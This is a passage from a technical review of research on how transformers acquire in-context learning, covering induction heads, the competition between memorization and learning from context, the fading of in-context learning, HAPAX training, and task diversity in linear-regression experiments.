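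*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) turns this into formulas. The network reads pairs of tokens and has to complete the last pair. Common tokens have a usual partner, which the network can memorize, but they sometimes appear with a different one. For example, "Turing" usually follows "Alan" in computer science books, but "Baker" occasionally does. Rare tokens are new every time, so the network can only complete their pairs by using the context.

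Suppose a share f_r of the queries are rare tokens, and a share f_v of the remaining queries have an unusual partner. Musat and colleagues proved that once the network has memorized the usual pairs, the gradient on the induction head falls to approximately this fraction of its former size:

f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

If 20% of queries are rare and 10% of the others have unusual partners, the fraction is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Burstiness counteracts this reduction because the gradient is about b times as large when the relevant pair appears b times in a long context, so three appearances would bring 0.28 back up to 0.84. Rare and ambiguous words help because memorization can't remove the loss on them, and burstiness helps because every repetition pushes the same circuit in the same direction. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) also found that repetition in the data made a similar look-up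 ability emerge earlier.

The proofs apply to simplified attention-only networks and treat the whole table of memorized pairs as one adjustable direction in the weights, which makes memorization easy. In the experiments by Musat and colleagues, memorization came first and delayed the induction head. The induction head can form first if a network has to learn thousands of separate associations.

### A race between two methods

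Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied how the number of item-label associations affects what a network learns. They generated K random items, gave each a fixed label of +1 or −1, and trained a one-layer transformer to label an item that always appeared among the 100 item-label pairs in its context. With far fewer than about 10,000 items, the network memorized the labels rather than learning from context, and with far more it did the reverse.

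When Nguyen and Reddy trained the memorizing part of the network separately, it could store the labels of up to 50,000 items, the largest number they tried, although storing more items took longer. Running out of room to memorize is therefore not the explanation.

Their simplified model adds the outputs of two parts, one that memorizes and one that looks for a match in the context. The matching part has two adjustable numbers: β, which sets how sharply it focuses on the matching item, and w, which sets how much the retrieved label counts. Early in training they grow as

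dβ/dt = (u/N) w e^β
dw/dt = (u/N)(e^β − kw)

Here N is the number of pairs in the context, k is between 0 and 1, and u is the average probability that the memorizing part gives the wrong label. Because β and w speed each other up, a long flat period ends in a jump. Both rates are also proportional to u, which starts at about one half and shrinks as memorization proceeds. If memorization finishes early enough, u reaches zero and the matching part never develops.

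The time needed to learn matching is proportional to N. The time needed to memorize K items grew roughly as K^0.7, an exponent that Nguyen and Reddy measured but did not derive. The threshold K* is the point where the two times are equal:

K* ∝ N^(1/0.7) ≈ N^1.43

The exponent measured in the full transformer was 1.41, close to the value predicted from separate experiments. Doubling the number of pairs in the context therefore multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. The threshold rises because the match is harder to find in a longer context.

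The model also explains why networks trained in the same way can end up with different abilities. The time to learn matching depends exponentially on the random starting value of β. In about 250 runs near the threshold, most networks either learned from context fairly early or never did.

How the time to form an induction head grows with context length depends on the model. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that it grows with the square of the context length in their two-layer network. Nguyen and Reddy found linear growth even with two layers. The idea of a race doesn't depend on which result is right for language models, but predicting a threshold for them would.

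### The ability can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer on 1,600 Omniglot characters for up to 50 million steps. In-context accuracy rose, then gradually fell back towards chance, while the training loss kept falling.

This is surprising because every training sequence was bursty, so the network could have answered all of them from the context. It saw only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10²⁷ possible sequences, so it wasn't seeing the same ones over and over. But it saw the same characters with the same labels millions of times, which gave it plenty of opportunity to memorize those pairings.

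| Change | Peak in-context accuracy | Later decline |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect | About as fast |
| Wider layers | Higher | Slower |
| More characters | Higher | Slower |
| 20 drawings per character instead of 10 | Higher | Faster |
| Zipf exponent of 1 | Reached much later | Slow |
| Zipf exponent of 2 | Ability never appears | None |

Learning from context also faded when Singh and colleagues replaced the images with token vectors from the LLaMA language models. It faded sooner than with images, though the token data sets had fewer examples.

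L2 regularization, which penalizes the squared size of the weights, could prevent the fading, at least for as long as training ran. But the regularized networks memorized little or nothing, and too strong a penalty brought the fading back. Applying the penalty only to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder, which are thought to hold memorized labels, reduced the fading, but applying it only to the attention layers did not.

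Nguyen and Reddy's model fits the last result. After the matching part has formed, memorization continues very slowly. Eventually the memorized labels are good enough that the matching part contributes little, and a penalty on the matching part's weights shrinks it. But in their model the ability fades only with such a penalty, and Singh and colleagues saw it fade without any regularization, so something other than the penalty must make the network rely less on the context. Reddy's earlier two-layer network showed no fading, and he suggested that larger networks might keep memorizing slowly.

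### What replaces it

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the fading in a two-layer network. They found that in-context learning gave way to a strategy they call context-constrained in-weights learning. It differs from ordinary memorization because the network memorized which label went with each character but could use this knowledge only to choose among the labels in the context. Suppose a character had the label 417 throughout training. Late in training, the network chose 417 whenever that label was in the context, even next to a different character. If 417 was missing, the network did little better than chance.

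The change was tracked by swapping the labels of the two characters in the context. Early in training, the network followed the swapped labels, but later it gave the label it had learned.

#### Shared parts

Both methods use nearly the same second layer, which attends to a label and copies it to the output, but their first layers differ. For in-context learning, the first layer's heads attend to the previous token, which connects each label to its character. In the hybrid method, they attend to the current token instead. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, the network's behaviour barely changed, except at the very start of training, so the first layer was responsible for the switch between methods.

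Sharing a layer also helps in-context learning to appear. When the researchers reassigned the labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network plateaued for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer from a network fully trained on fixed labels. In-context learning thus emerged more easily when another method also worked.

The borrowed layer may have helped because it had once served in-context learning. To rule this out, the researchers took second layers from a network whose training data allowed only the hybrid method. These layers also helped, but only if they came from the middle of training, after about 10 to 32 million sequences. A network that had fully learned the hybrid method did not go on to learn from context, even when trained on bursty data. "Coopetition" refers to this mix of cooperation and competition.

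#### Making it last

Singh and colleagues summarise these interactions in a small model:

loss = (E_context + μ) × E_hybrid + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

E_context is the error in learning three vectors, a, b and c, and E_hybrid is the error in learning d, b and c. The shared vectors b and c stand for the second layer, and a and d stand for the two uses of the first layer. The last term penalises having both a and d. Because d has more numbers to learn than a, the network learns the context method first. The constant μ is the error that remains when that method is fully learned. If μ is above zero, the hybrid method eventually replaces the context method, but if μ is zero, the network keeps the method it learned faster.

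A likely source of μ in the Omniglot task is that the network has to match two different drawings of a character, while the memorized label never changes. Singh and colleagues therefore put an exact copy of the query image in the context, and in-context learning then lasted in both the two-layer network and a 12-layer one. The 12-layer result is less conclusive, because even without exact copies, in-context learning had not completely faded by the end of the run. Bratulić and colleagues used the same change to make in-context learning appear on more complex images.

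### The effect of architecture

Networks trained on the same data can differ in how much they use the context. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary 12-layer network with two alternatives trained on Omniglot. One grew from four layers to 12 during training by duplicating some of its layers, and the other looped through the same four layers three times. Both retained more in-context learning than the ordinary network and memorized less. When the labels changed in every sequence, both also learned to use the context earlier, although all the networks eventually reached nearly 100% accuracy.

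The advantage could come from having few distinct layers early in training rather than from growth itself, because an ordinary four-layer network performed much like the grown one. The effect of depth also varies across studies. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 layers favoured in-context learning more than four did, while Singh and colleagues found no clear trend.

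Chen and colleagues also found that a larger image encoder almost eliminated in-context learning, perhaps because each image then carried enough information to make memorization easy. When they changed the architecture to process the context and the query separately, the network could do both in-context learning and memorization well. The conflict between the two therefore comes partly from the standard transformer, not only from the data.

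### What this means for language models

The training distribution determines which methods reduce the loss. Memorization is enough if the same associations always hold, but a model also needs the context if names and meanings change between documents. The distribution alone doesn't determine which method a network uses at a given point in training. In the image-label experiments, that also depended on the starting weights, the architecture and the length of training.

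Kapl and colleagues found similar effects of architecture in language models with up to 3 billion weights. They trained a standard, a grown and a looped model on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The grown and looped models' predictions improved more over the course of a document than the standard model's, partly because they started out worse. The grown model overtook the standard one after about 1,000 tokens, but the looped model, which has fewer weights, never caught up. On school maths problems with eight demonstrations, the grown model's accuracy was about 7 points higher than the standard model's.

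Singh and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had documented in-context learning fading in large language models, and they did not test any. Later evidence suggests that it does not fade in these models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) followed seven Pythia models, a family of openly available language models, through 143,000 training steps. Their induction heads formed early and then stayed about as strong or weakened slightly, but accuracy with demonstrations kept rising until the end of training.

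Text has several properties that should help in-context learning persist. Its vocabulary is large and roughly Zipfian, and these properties delayed fading in the Omniglot experiments. Repeated tokens are exact copies, and in-context learning lasted under that condition. New names and new uses of old words also keep appearing, so a model can never finish memorizing. Nobody has shown that these properties explain why Pythia's accuracy kept rising, but together they make the Omniglot result a poor basis for predicting that language models will lose in-context learning.

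The risk is probably greatest for small models trained for a very long time on limited data. An average score could hide a partial decline, since a model might improve at familiar tasks while getting worse at using unfamiliar labels. The training loss might not reveal this either, because it kept falling in the Omniglot experiments while the ability to learn from context disappeared. To detect the decline, developers would have to test the model on new associations throughout training.

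## Repeated word pairs in text and the heads that copy them

Reddy and others showed how an induction head forms when every training sequence contains something to look up. Ordinary text isn't structured this way, but it repeats word pairs, so a model that can copy earlier pairs predicts it better. Researchers have measured how much repetition a model needs before it learns to copy, and have tested whether prompting still works when training doesn't reward copying.

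### The copying hypothesis

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads produce most of the in-context learning in large transformers. They defined in-context learning as predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. To find induction heads, they showed models a sequence of random tokens twice. They classified a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised that token's probability.

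In models with at least two layers, the loss difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same period. The loss difference never jumped in models with one layer, which can't normally form an induction head.

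The change also shows up in single words. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two interventions support the hypothesis. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could match on the previous token, one-layer models made the jump too, and deeper models made it sooner. In small attention-only models, ablating (removing) the induction heads eliminated almost all of the loss difference.

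"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" has no ablations for its largest models, only evidence that the heads and the jump appeared together. It acknowledges that something else could cause both, such as the model learning to combine the work of different layers. The loss difference could also stay at 0.4 nats while the mechanism behind it changed.

Literal copying can't explain why most prompts work. In the prompt about Einstein and Gandhi, the words after "was" are "German" and "Indian", so a head that copies what came after the last "was" would make "Indian" more likely, not "Polish". Olsson and colleagues therefore suggested that the same heads, or similar ones, also match tokens that are similar but not identical, and complete patterns more loosely.

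### How much repetition is enough

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied which properties of text make induction heads form. They first trained small two-layer models on web text, varying the share of text chunks that contained any repeated pair of tokens. A larger share produced stronger induction heads, and none formed when only 30% of chunks had a repeated pair.

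They then split repetition into two quantities, which make the idea of burstiness in image sequences more precise:

- **Frequency** is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context.
- **Reliability** is the share of those repeats that have the same next token as before.

In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. B follows A both times, and F follows E both times. But the second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the second F. Two of the four repeats therefore keep their successor, so the reliability is 0.5.

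Aoyama and colleagues counted how often each token follows another in web text and generated 64-token sequences from those counts, controlling the frequency and reliability in the second half of each sequence. They trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities.

Reliability mattered more than frequency. Heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped, although repeated pairs are equally common in both cases (0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of tokens). At a reliability of 0.1, where copying the token that followed last time would be wrong nine times out of ten, no heads formed at any frequency.

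They summarised the grid with an S-shaped curve for the strength of the best head, which depends on

0.472 log(frequency) + 1.251 log(reliability) + 2.322

The predicted strength is half its maximum where this expression equals zero, which gives the boundary

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The required reliability is about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01, 0.37 at 0.1, and 0.20 at 0.5.

The boundary is approximate. At a frequency of 0.1, heads did not form at a reliability of 0.2 but did at 0.3, where the curve predicts a strength of only 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reliability at which heads start to form at this frequency is therefore somewhat below the fitted value of 0.37.

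#### Real text falls below the boundary

The formula fits ordinary text much less well. In CC-100, the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, 64-token stretches have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07. At that frequency, the formula requires a reliability of about 0.30 for induction heads to form, but models trained on these stretches still formed them.

Part of the gap arises because only the second half of each generated sequence contains repeats, so a nominal frequency of 0.34 is about 0.17 over the whole sequence. Correcting for this lowers the required reliability to 0.23, which is still more than three times that of CC-100.

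A more likely reason is that real repetition is uneven. The generator gives every repeated token the same chance of keeping its successor, while in real text some words keep theirs much more often than others. Suppose 5% of repeats are first names that always come before the same surname, and the other 95% keep their successor only 2% of the time. The average reliability is then about 0.07, as in CC-100, but copying works every time for the names. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether a uniform rate is a sensible model of language. The boundary is good evidence that both quantities matter, but real training sets don't have to meet it.

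#### Zipf's law and word categories

In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues replaced the counts from web text with artificial ones. They varied whether word frequencies were uniform, bell-shaped or Zipfian, and whether each word affected the next. They also varied whether words fell into categories whose members tend to be followed by similar words, much as nouns are.

With frequency and reliability both at 0.9, heads formed under all three frequency distributions, with or without categories, as long as each word affected the next. With both at 0.1, no heads formed. The distribution and the categories made a difference only near the boundary between settings where heads formed and settings where they didn't. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when the data were Zipfian and had categories.

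Zipf's law matters less here than in the Omniglot experiments, but the two results are compatible because Aoyama and colleagues tested only whether copying heads formed, not whether a model could also memorize.

When words did not affect the next word, no head showed the usual attention pattern, and it remains unexplained why some models trained on very repetitive data could still copy.

### When the heads appear

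The time at which induction heads appear is surprisingly predictable. If each training update uses B sequences of C tokens, Aoyama and colleagues found that the heads start to form after about

updates = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Multiplying by the B × C tokens in each update gives

tokens = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Three training runs averaged about 3,200 updates. Doubling the number of sequences per update reduces the updates needed by 23% but increases the tokens needed by 55%.

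The formula was fitted to 35 models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and its predicted token counts had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed counts. When fitted to only four fifths of the models, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the rest.

In text, longer contexts reduce the number of updates needed to form an induction head, although Muşat and colleagues proved that they delay it in a look-up task. Aoyama and colleagues' explanation is that a longer context mostly adds distractors in a look-up task, while in text it also adds repeated pairs and gives the model more tokens to learn from in each update. These benefits may level off, and some of Aoyama and colleagues' models with very long contexts formed induction heads later.

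In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, using ten training runs per size. The ability to continue a repeated string appeared suddenly, at a point that varied from run to run. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never did. This differs from the finding that model size had no detectable effect on the timing.

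The two teams measured different things, which may explain their disagreement. Aoyama and colleagues looked at where the heads attended, while Baherwani and colleagues checked whether the model's most probable next token was correct. Correct answers can appear later than the attention pattern, as they did in a model that Aoyama and colleagues examined. Baherwani and colleagues also showed that attention was the main obstacle. They inserted the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump into the same model just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance.

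#### Supplying the heads in advance

If a model needs time to build these heads, an earlier round of training could help it build them sooner. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) tested such "pre-pretraining", mostly with natural language. After 10 million words of the main training, the pre-pretrained models had 45% lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) than models that started from random weights. After 300 million words, their perplexity was only 1% lower.

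Transplanting a single induction circuit into a randomly initialized model recovered about 80% of the benefit at 30 million words. A circuit from a model trained on synthetic data had working induction heads before the main training began, and it determined where later induction heads formed.

Synthetic data can therefore help a model learn to copy earlier, but this helps only until the model would have learned to copy without it. Lower perplexity is also not direct evidence of better few-shot performance.

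### Heads that carry the task

Evidence that copying lowers the loss late in a text doesn't show that copying makes few-shot prompts work. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output carries information about the task the prompt demonstrates.

Finding a function vector head takes three steps:

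1. Average the head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals.
2. Shuffle the answers in a new prompt so that its demonstrations no longer show the task.
3. Replace the head's output with the average and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

A large rise means that the head's output can supply the task even when the demonstrations do not.

Yin and Steinhardt examined 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In seven of them, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function vector heads did not overlap. The two properties were still correlated, so removing induction heads could also remove some function vector heads. To separate the effects, they removed induction heads while keeping the strongest function vector heads, then did the reverse, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each.

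In models with more than a billion weights, removing the induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing the function vector heads lowered it substantially. On the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers therefore comes from using the same name for both measurements.

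The balance depends partly on architecture. When Kapl and colleagues repeated these ablations on their grown and looped models, removing many induction heads hurt few-shot performance more than in a standard model.

Induction heads could still matter as a stage in training. In the Pythia models they appeared around step 1,000, and function vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that learning to copy helps a model develop the more abstract mechanism. Watching heads develop can't confirm this, because a model might have developed function vector heads without learning to copy first.

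### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this directly by changing the training. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from "hapax legomenon", the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves a token out of the loss whenever the pair formed by that token and the one before it has already appeared in the context:

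leave out token j if (xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) for some earlier i

If "Marie Curie" appears twice, for example, the second "Curie" doesn't count. The model still reads it, but gets no reward for predicting it.

Two models with a billion weights each were trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads scored above 80% on the matching test for induction heads at some point in training. Only one head did in the HAPAX model, and its score rose gradually.

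Şahin and colleagues trained a third model for 5,000 steps, leaving out as many tokens as HAPAX did but choosing them at random. This model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX at the same step, so losing a third of the training signal did not cause HAPAX's low accuracy.

#### Few-shot accuracy

Şahin and colleagues then gave the models 34 tasks with five demonstrations each. The model normally can't copy the right answer from the prompt, as with "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt". But some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in a demonstration by chance. In a second version of the test, the researchers chose demonstrations that never contained the right answer.

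| Tasks | Ordinary model, % correct | HAPAX, % correct | Ordinary model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitalisation (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translating words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying sentences and answering questions (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
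| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed in the standard test, and HAPAX did better once the answers were excluded. The ability to use demonstrations also appeared at about the same point in training in both models, so a model can learn it without suddenly forming many strong induction heads. HAPAX models developed function vector heads too, and removing those heads lowered accuracy. This counts against the idea that strong copying has to come first.

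The difference between 22.1% and 15.1% probably overstates HAPAX's advantage. Excluding the right answer penalises any model that chooses among the labels it has been shown, which is normally a good strategy. On a four-answer task that asks which instrument a musician plays, the ordinary model fell from 23.9% to zero. HAPAX training discourages repetition, so it suits this version of the test.

The fairest comparisons are on word forms and translation, where excluding the answer made almost no difference. HAPAX scored higher than the ordinary model on both. For example, it scored 78.2% on putting verbs into the past tense, compared with 55.3%.

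HAPAX was much worse than the ordinary model at classification. In the standard test, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 17.4% on judging sentiment and from 32.7% to 5.6% on sorting news by topic. These tasks require the model to reuse a label from the prompt. The drop fits the finding by Min and colleagues that replacing the label words did more harm than keeping them but assigning them to examples at random. HAPAX also did much worse on tasks whose answer is always in the prompt. When asked for the first of three listed items, it was right 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. Copying is therefore important for some uses of prompting, even if others can develop without it.

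#### What the jump in the loss measured

Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens, using only tokens that copying could not predict. The ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared, and both models improved gradually. The jump that Olsson and colleagues saw therefore mostly reflects learning to copy. The jump can dominate the average because repeated pairs make up nearly a third of the training tokens.

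#### How far the test reaches

The main results come from one training run per method. Two more runs of each, with different random seeds and hardware, showed similar patterns. A pair of models with 2.8 billion weights also showed similar patterns, with HAPAX scoring 25.2% and the ordinary model 23.0% in the standard test. All these models are weak by current standards, and the translation scores are so low that they are weak evidence of how well a capable model would do.

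HAPAX also weakened copying without eliminating it. A stricter version, which also excluded pairs of similar tokens such as "National" with and without a leading space, reduced copying by 89%. Its accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, but it excluded more than half the training tokens, so the loss of other useful training could explain much of the drop.

HAPAX left the training text unchanged, which is its most important limit as evidence for theories about the pretraining distribution. Repeated pairs remained in the input, where they could still help the model predict other tokens. The loss also still included phrases that follow a common template with different words. For example, a page that lists "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing" still rewards a model for working out that the next entry needs a capital. HAPAX therefore shows that few-shot learning can develop with much less reward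 for exact copying, but not that it can develop from text without repeated structure.

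## How many tasks the training data must contain: linear regression

Repetition within a document rewards a model for using its context, but it doesn't explain how a model can handle a task that no document contained. Transformers trained on GINC's five concepts couldn't use prompts built from new concepts, but web text contains far more than five tasks. Nobody knows how many, so researchers have studied how the number of tasks affects models trained on linear regression, where they can count the tasks and calculate the best possible answer to every prompt.

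### Functions as tasks

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues introduced the set-up in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). Each training sequence holds input-output pairs from one hidden function, and the model has to predict every output from the pairs before it. In the linear case an input x is a list of d random numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of them:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d, or y = w · x for short

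The task is the list of weights w, which stays the same throughout a sequence and changes from one sequence to the next. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal recount in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) that a transformer trained on inputs of 20 numbers gave correct outputs for a new function after 20 demonstrations, just enough to determine 20 unknown weights. Similar training worked for small neural networks and, less exactly, for decision trees.

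In those experiments, every sequence had a new w. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) limited the number of tasks. Before training, they drew M lists of weights from a normal distribution, and every training sequence used one of those M tasks with fresh inputs and noise. Each input had 8 numbers, each sequence had 16 pairs, and the noise added to each output had a variance σ² of 0.25. They trained an 8-layer transformer for 500,000 steps on 256 sequences at a time, or 128 million sequences in all. They then tested it on the M training tasks and on new tasks from the same distribution.

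As in the Omniglot experiments, the training sequences are laid out like prompts, so these experiments test only whether a model can perform tasks it wasn't trained on.

### Two reference predictors

A predictor that knows the M training tasks, and knows that every sequence uses one of them, should apply Bayes' rule to that list. Its estimate of the weights is

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σₗ exp(−Eₗ / 2σ²)

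Here Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that training task i would make on the demonstrations so far, and pᵢ is the posterior probability of that task. The prior cancels because all M tasks are equally common. This predictor, which later work calls the memorizing predictor, has the lowest possible average loss on the training distribution.

For tasks drawn from the whole bell curve, the best predictor is ridge regression:

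ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs so far, y is the list of their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The term σ²I pulls the weights towards zero when the demonstrations are few or noisy. Without it, this would be the ordinary least-squares fit. Ridge regression is also a Bayesian average, but its prior is the bell curve instead of the list of training tasks, so it doesn't depend on which tasks were in the training data.

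The two predictors are easiest to compare with a single weight, so that a task is the slope of a line through zero. Suppose the training data contain only the slopes −1 and +1, and the prompt comes from a new slope of 0.5. For simplicity, every input is 1 and every output is exactly 0.5. The slope +1 misses each output by 0.5 and the slope −1 misses it by 1.5, so their squared errors differ by 2.25 − 0.25 = 2. Dividing by 2σ² = 0.5 gives 4, so each demonstration multiplies the odds of +1 over −1 by e⁴, or about 55. With one weight, ridge regression simplifies to ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + 0.25).

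| Demonstrations | Memorizing predictor's slope | Ridge regression's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.444 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.492 |

The memorizing predictor assigns probability to only two slopes, and it settles on +1 because that is the nearer of the two to the true slope, 0.5. Its estimate would equal 0.5 only while it gave +1 a probability of 75%, and any further evidence would move the estimate away from 0.5. Ridge regression's estimate gets closer to 0.5 with every demonstration.

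On the training slopes, it is the memorizing predictor that does better. If the true slope is +1, it estimates 0.999 after a single demonstration, while ridge regression estimates only 0.8. Gradient descent lowers the loss on training tasks, so one would expect it to favour the memorizing predictor.

The gap narrows as the number of training tasks grows. With a hundred slopes spread between −3 and 3, one would lie close to 0.5, and the memorizing predictor would use it. But when each task has eight weights instead of a single slope, the training list must be far longer for every possible new task to have a close match.

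### Where the models switch

When Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on up to about 64 (2⁶) tasks, the models matched the memorizing predictor, doing as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, the transformers did much better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks and approached the performance of ridge regression, but their loss on the training tasks was higher than the memorizing predictor's.

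Too little training doesn't seem to explain why these models failed to memorize so many tasks. If it did, more training on the same tasks should move them towards the memorizing predictor. When the researchers doubled and then quadrupled the number of sequences per step, models trained on up to 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384) moved away from ridge regression, but those trained on 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more moved closer to it. Doubling the number of training steps instead gave the same threshold. Even in the shortest runs, each of those 32,768 tasks appeared in about 3,900 sequences.

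A smaller transformer, whose threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, was trained for four times as many steps. With fewer tasks than the threshold, its predictions first moved closer to those of ridge regression and then moved away. With more tasks, they kept moving closer for all 2 million steps.

Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorized a blurred version of the tasks. A blurred version of the slopes −1 and +1, for example, would give some probability to 0.5 as well. They built a memorizing predictor that replaced each training task with a small bell curve, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformers still did better. The researchers also tested the models on tasks halfway between two training tasks. A model trained on 32 tasks failed on these, as the memorizing predictor did, but one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression.

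The threshold grew surprisingly slowly, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 weights to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. It doubled each time the number of weights doubled, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of weights. This is the most encouraging result for language, because no training set could cover every possible task.

The threshold also depends on the model and how it is trained. It fell when the researchers penalized large weights more strongly, though the predictions also got worse, and it rose when they made the small transformer deeper or wider. A network that can memorize more easily needs more tasks before it stops memorizing, much as in the Omniglot experiments.

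### Is this Bayesian?

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because the Bayesian predictor for the pretraining distribution is the memorizing one, which gives new tasks zero prior probability. Models that solve new tasks must therefore differ from that predictor, and in these experiments the difference helped them on new tasks.

Other regression experiments support the Bayesian view. Panwar and colleagues trained transformers on two kinds of task. The first weight was always +3 in one kind and always −3 in the other, and the remaining weights were random. A Bayesian predictor should start with an estimate of 0 for the first weight, the average of the two values, and then move to +3 or −3 as the demonstrations reveal the kind of task. The weight implied by the transformer's predictions did this almost exactly. When the +3 tasks were twice as common, it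 started near 1, the weighted average (3 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3). When the first number of every input in a prompt was zero, the demonstrations carried no evidence about the first weight, and the estimate did not change.

They also repeated the experiment with a limited number of tasks, from 2 to 2²⁰. By the end of training, models trained on up to 64 tasks agreed with the memorizing predictor on new tasks, and models trained on at least 4,096 agreed with ridge regression. Models trained on 128 to 2,048 tasks first matched ridge regression on new tasks and then got worse, the same fading that Singh and colleagues saw with Omniglot characters. Panwar and colleagues describe this as an apparent deviation from Bayesian inference and suggest that a preference for simple solutions might explain it.

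#### Adding a cost for complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn that suggestion into a formula. They treat training itself as Bayesian inference, in which the hypotheses are whole strategies, namely the memorizing predictor and a generalizing one (ridge regression, in this case). The memorizing predictor fits the training data better but takes longer to describe, because its description has to include every training task. After N steps of training, the log odds of memorizing over generalizing are

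log odds = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training data. The complexity cost is ΔK = log 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β), where K is the size of a predictor's code and data after compression. The exponent α accounts for networks learning less from each additional step, and β sets how heavily complexity counts. The trained model's output should then be an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these odds.

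Early in training N is small, the complexity cost dominates, and the model generalises. Later the evidence in favour of memorizing catches up. The changeover comes at

N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.5, γ is 1, ΔL is 0.1 and ΔK is 20. The changeover comes after (20/0.1)² = 40,000 steps. If doubling the number of tasks doubles the complexity cost and halves the advantage in loss, the changeover comes after (40/0.05)² = 640,000 steps, 16 times as many. An experimenter would see a threshold in the number of tasks if most training runs ended before that point.

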